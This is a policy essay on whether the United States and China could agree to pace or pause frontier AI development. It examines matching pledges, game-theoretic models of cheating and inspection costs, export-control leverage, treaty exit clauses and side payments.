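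Under the plan, each frontier company first gives outside evaluators the same access as its employees. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, above all China. Amodei describes several levels of such agreement, from most feasible to hardest, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The first three rows of the table cover these levels, and the last two add stricter measures. The final column is a judgement based on what each government has said so far.

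| Measure | United States | China | What matching would yield now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Would probably accept | Would probably accept | A ban, mostly on things both already oppose |
| Tests before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Expects to exchange methods but opposes global governance | Favours global standards | An exchange of methods |
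| Speed limit on AI that improves itself | Trump rejects limits on pace | Rejected the American companies' calls to slow down | Nothing |
| Pacing of all frontier development | Trump rejects limits on pace | Rejected the American companies' calls to slow down | Nothing |
| A pause | No offer | No offer | Nothing |

Even the ban could be harder to agree on than it looks. The United States and China have already renounced biological weapons by treaty, so promising not to make them with AI would add little. A duty to stop users from making them would demand more, especially of Chinese developers who let anyone download their models, because users can remove the safeguards. China might be less willing than the United States to accept that duty, while the United States is less willing to give a global body any say over releases.

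Amodei argues that a country would give up little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and compares a speed limit to the treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. The comparison holds only if the second-best AI can still deter an attack, as a smaller nuclear arsenal can. If a small lead in AI could be decisive, both governments have more reason to refuse a limit. Beijing may also find the precedent unappealing. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, a columnist recalls mentioning American–Soviet nuclear cooperation to someone in Beijing, who replied that it "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

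A pause goes further than Amodei wants. A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Others want to stop. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research but let people keep using today's AI.

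### Why matching might yield almost nothing

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which warned that competition discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. Anthropic has concluded that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. If that is right, a slowdown would need both the United States and China, and a matching pledge can't require more than the less willing of the two accepts.

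The American president has publicly ruled out any restraint on the pace of AI development. A Chinese promise to match American restraint would therefore require nothing of China, and an American promise to match Chinese restraint would require nothing of the United States until China slowed down. Both governments could keep their promises while continuing to race, and each could blame the other.

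Distrust can lower the limit further. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that American companies would obey an agreement because American law would enforce it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. It adds that China, being behind, would gain by speeding up while everyone else slowed down. This claim about intentions is hard to test, but an American president who doesn't believe it could still refuse a deal because nobody can check what China is doing. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, describe the science of verification as still at an early stage.

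This case is strong for what matching would yield today but weaker for what it could yield later, because neither government has made the other a serious public offer. The Center for American Progress urged the two countries to use a planned September dialogue to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development, but neither government's list of results from that month's summit mentions the subject. AI Impacts, a research group, asks what would stop a handful of company heads and China's leader from agreeing to a pause if they wanted one. Part of the answer is that the company heads don't speak for Trump and Xi may not want a pause.

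Positions can also change quickly. Le Grand Continent's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026) recalls that as recently as January, Amodei thought slowing down was basically impossible because autocracies would carry on regardless. Singer writes that Beijing has rejected slowing down, but may change its mind if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. An analyst quoted in The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, but the newspaper also reports that Beijing had just updated its own framework for AI risks.

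### Steps that don't wait for a rival

Anthropic has begun restraining itself without a deal. In September it committed to outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. Anthropic went further in November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. It now waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and it is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

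So Amodei would accept a wait four to six times as long if competitors had to accept it too, as the model of matching predicts. But this is only one company's offer, and no promise can bind China the way a law can bind American competitors.

A leader gives up less by taking the first step if it has more time before its follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a leading country and a follower that is six months behind. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from learning from the leader, and the rest comes from its own research. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap closes, so catching up takes 12 months rather than six.

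In Gan's example, a race carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research continuing, lowers this to 29 percent. If both countries pause for that year, the risk is 27 percent, so the leader can get nearly all the benefit of a year's pause without the follower's consent. The leader can't safely pause alone for more than a year, but a joint two-year pause lowers the risk to 7 percent.

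These figures depend on the very convenient assumption that the first country to complete the transition to superhuman AI ends the danger from both countries' programmes, perhaps by some defensive action. If each programme stays dangerous until it finishes, the risk after a two-year joint pause is still 79 percent. The 80 percent starting point is an illustration rather than an estimate, and is based on another group's judgements.

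Gan's results are less encouraging about rules like Anthropic's waiting period. A rule that makes researchers use a model several months old lowers the leader's own risk of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 68 percent if there is no rival, but raises the total risk from 80 to 87 percent if a rival is racing. The rule slows the leader mostly near the end, when models are most capable, which lets a less careful follower catch up at the most dangerous point. A two-week wait at one company is much milder, but the result is a reason to want China included before a long waiting period becomes law.

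How much the United States could do alone depends on how far behind China is. The online essay *America First* argues that only one country can produce a frontier model, and raises the possibility that the United States could pace AI by itself. *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (Vagle 2026) compares the fear of losing to China with the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. But Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories are not far behind in model intelligence and that a shortage of computing power is what holds them back.

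If Vagle is right, the United States can leave China out of an agreement for a while without losing its lead. This would be a temporary version of the treaties that went ahead without a laggard. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends starting at home and moving to international pacing as early as possible. The Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* treats cooperation among democracies as only a first step, because the dangers affect everyone. Going first can therefore gain some time and create a base for a wider agreement, but a long slowdown would still need China's participation.

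### Threatening to throttle China

The United States could also try to get China to accept more restraint. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) assume that China will not agree to a deal that puts it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be prepared to threaten to hold back China's AI by restricting trade to get a deal that slows both countries.

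The threat would make the outcome without an agreement worse, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions did. China might reject second place if it expected to catch up in an open race. But it might accept second place for a time if refusing would leave it much further behind, as Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922.

The strength of the threat depends heavily on whether China can make its own chips. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares an American policy of selling China controlled access to computing power with one of strictly enforcing limits on it. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms could use.

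| Year and Chinese chip production | Controlled access | Strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7 times | 12 times |
| 2030, production grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| 2030, production grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Throttling would more than triple the American advantage in 2030 if Chinese production grows slowly, but would raise it only from three times to five if production grows quickly. Chinese leaders who are confident about their chip industry would therefore have less to fear from throttling, and the threat of it would give them another reason to build up that industry. In late 2025 the United States offered to sell China chips that China didn't want, according to The National Interest's *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength* (2025).

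China can also retaliate. ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans* notes that it has reduced its dependence on the American market and has already held back shipments of critical minerals and magnets. McFaul's *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (2026) estimates that a sharp break with the Chinese economy would cost the United States more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade. A threat limited to chips and rented computing power would cost much less, but Rhodium Group still expects fear of retaliation to keep Washington from committing fully to strict limits.

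Perhaps the biggest problem is that Washington is already using much of its leverage for other purposes. Nobody offered to lift the November chip rule in return for pacing. Amodei wants to keep export controls in place to protect the American lead during a slowdown, but Goldstein and Salib's threat is useful only if China can avoid the throttling by agreeing. The same restriction can't fully serve both purposes. China's commerce ministry has already dismissed Amodei's combination of controls and a slowdown as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

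So a threat can still be a way around the law when both countries are pivotal, but only under narrow conditions. The United States would have to offer relief that China wanted, keep the offer open and be willing to bear the retaliation if China refused. China would also need some assurance that it would not be in second place permanently.

### Why a pause gets harder to keep

Gan models how long the two governments could keep an agreement to pause if either might secretly resume development. During the pause, both continue safety research but neither improves its models, so the gap between them stays the same. Both keep adding chips, however, and computing power doubles every six months. Gan assumes that four times the computing power makes research only twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year.

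A follower that started cheating on the first day of the pause would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. If it started after a year, it would need 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. The leader has to discover the cheating and restart within that time, so after two years it has less than half as long to respond, even though the visible gap has not changed.

Gan then works out whether each government would rather comply. In the example, a country values survival at 1 and control over the future at 4. It expects half of that control unless one side breaks out, meaning that it cheats and the other doesn't respond in time. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2.

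| Outcome | Risk of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 10% | 2.5 each |
| Both race | 40% | 1.0 each |
| One breaks out | 20% | 3.2 to the cheat, 0.6 to the other |

If both pause, for example, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Cheating yields 3.2 if it succeeds. If inspectors discover it in time, the other country restarts and both end up in a race worth 1.0. Let *p* be the chance that inspectors discover the cheating in time. A government has no reason to cheat if 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p* is no more than 2.5, which requires *p* to be at least 32 percent.

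As the warning gets shorter, inspectors have to work faster to keep that chance at 32 percent, which makes inspections more expensive. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

| Months into the pause | Time the follower needs to catch up (months) | Cost of inspections to each country | Payoff from pausing after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
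| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost of enough inspections passes 1.5 after 18.9 months, and from then on both countries would rather race than pay it. If the two countries gain different amounts from a pause, the one that gains less limits how much inspection they can agree on, which closely parallels Underdal's law. In matching terms, the most restraint each government will accept can fall during a pause even if its attitude to AI never changes.

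The date moves a great deal with the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Last month at which both would still agree to pause |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader expects 60 percent of control in a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never |

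The row on control supports Goldstein and Salib's premise. A follower that expects to end up with the smaller share gains less from a pause and more from a successful breakout, so it has less reason to comply. The last row suggests that a pause between near equals would be harder to enforce. A follower with equal computing power would need only 4.4 months to close a six-month gap, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much inspection.

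Gan's payoffs are invented, and nobody knows what inspections would cost. The model's cost covers only resources, but each government would also worry about the secrets that foreign inspectors might learn. Including that worry would shorten the agreement. A more cautious safety standard would shorten it too, because at the lowest level of inspection that removes the incentive to cheat, a country that cheated would still succeed 68 percent of the time. Reducing this to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much inspection and cost each country about 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains.

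The agreement also depends on each government being willing to restart if the other cheats. In Gan's wider scenario, where the risks are much higher, the leader would at first rather keep waiting than join a race that would probably end in catastrophe. Its threat to restart is therefore not credible, and no amount of inspection can deter cheating. The threat becomes credible after about six months of safety research, but the agreement is then workable only until month 10.4.

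The AI Futures Project has proposed a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040. In Gan's basic example, the two countries would stop agreeing before the end of the second year. The example means that inspections would have to get cheaper or better as computing power grew, though it doesn't prove that a five-year pause would fail.

### How an agreement would end

Another way to deal with the shrinking warning is to plan the end of the agreement in advance. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers a cap on the computing power that NATO countries and China may use to train a model. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them set out specific conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most just explained how a dissatisfied country could leave.

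A good condition for relaxing the cap would reflect the danger, leave governments some control, be easy to verify and have worked before. Finke ranks them in that order and finds that they conflict. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it may arrive while AI is still dangerous, and companies can spend the last months preparing to race. A panel of experts could assess the danger better, but a government might not accept the panel's judgement on something so important.

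Finke recommends a fixed period of restraint, with a new organisation set up at the start. After that period, the organisation would specify the conditions for safely continuing development, and Finke expects members to raise the cap in stages. A fixed period could also answer part of Goldstein and Salib's concern, since China might accept second place more readily for three years than permanently.

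The ratchet would matter here too, because the laggard could end a cap that expired unless both countries renewed it, but would be less willing to sign up to one that lasted until both agreed to raise it. The new organisation might avoid the choice between these two kinds of cap, but the two governments would have to agree on who ran it.

Finke would also let a country withdraw after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The fastest builders have needed about that long to build a large AI data centre, so members would have time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. If one of two rivals gave notice, the other could prepare to restart at the same time. A country that wanted to get ahead would therefore do better to cheat secretly than to leave openly, so an exit clause can't replace inspections.

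### Votes, unequal limits and side payments

*Majority voting* does not work when there are two pivotal rivals. The Toda Peace Institute proposes a body with broad membership that would work alongside the UN and have the authority to restrict the most dangerous systems. But the more reluctant rival would first have to agree to join, and the United States has already threatened governments that were about to outvote it on shipping rules.

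*Unequal limits* might survive because they could address China's fear of permanent second place. Suppose American models score 100 on some scale and Chinese models score 80. If American models may improve by 5 points a year and Chinese models by 7, the Chinese models would catch up after ten years. China would have a path to equality, and the United States would keep its lead throughout a first agreement of less than ten years.

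But the two countries would become more alike, which in Gan's model leaves each less time to respond to cheating. Terms that make a deal more acceptable to China at first can therefore make it harder to keep later. Nobody has a reliable scale of this kind, and an American president would also have to defend a stricter limit for American companies. Unequal duties may be easier to agree on where they don't affect who is ahead. For instance, Chinese companies could accept tighter safeguards on downloadable models, while American companies could agree to wait longer before using new models for research.

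*Side payments* remain possible too, but paying for a pause with chips could undermine it. Chips are the obvious thing to offer because China has too little computing power, but they would also help it catch up, and a follower that relies more on its own research gives the leader less warning. Gan finds that restrictions have the opposite effect. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months to the time it needs to catch up, and halving how fast it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months.

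Paying for the other side's inspections would be safer, but it wouldn't achieve much in this example. If the leader expects 55 percent of the control in a race, it gains 1.56 from a joint pause and the follower gains 1.44. Spending the leader's small surplus on the follower's inspections would extend the agreement only from 10.8 months to about 12.

Help with safety research looks more promising. Gan estimates that if both countries commit to the same amount of safety research during the pause and can verify it, the agreement lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9. The pause becomes less dangerous, so each country has more to lose by breaking it. The gain remains as long as verifying the research raises the cost of inspections by less than 27 percent. American laboratories could share methods for making models safe, and tools that let inspectors check a data centre without seeing everything in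 it. They would have to choose carefully what to share, since some methods that make a model safer may also make it more capable.
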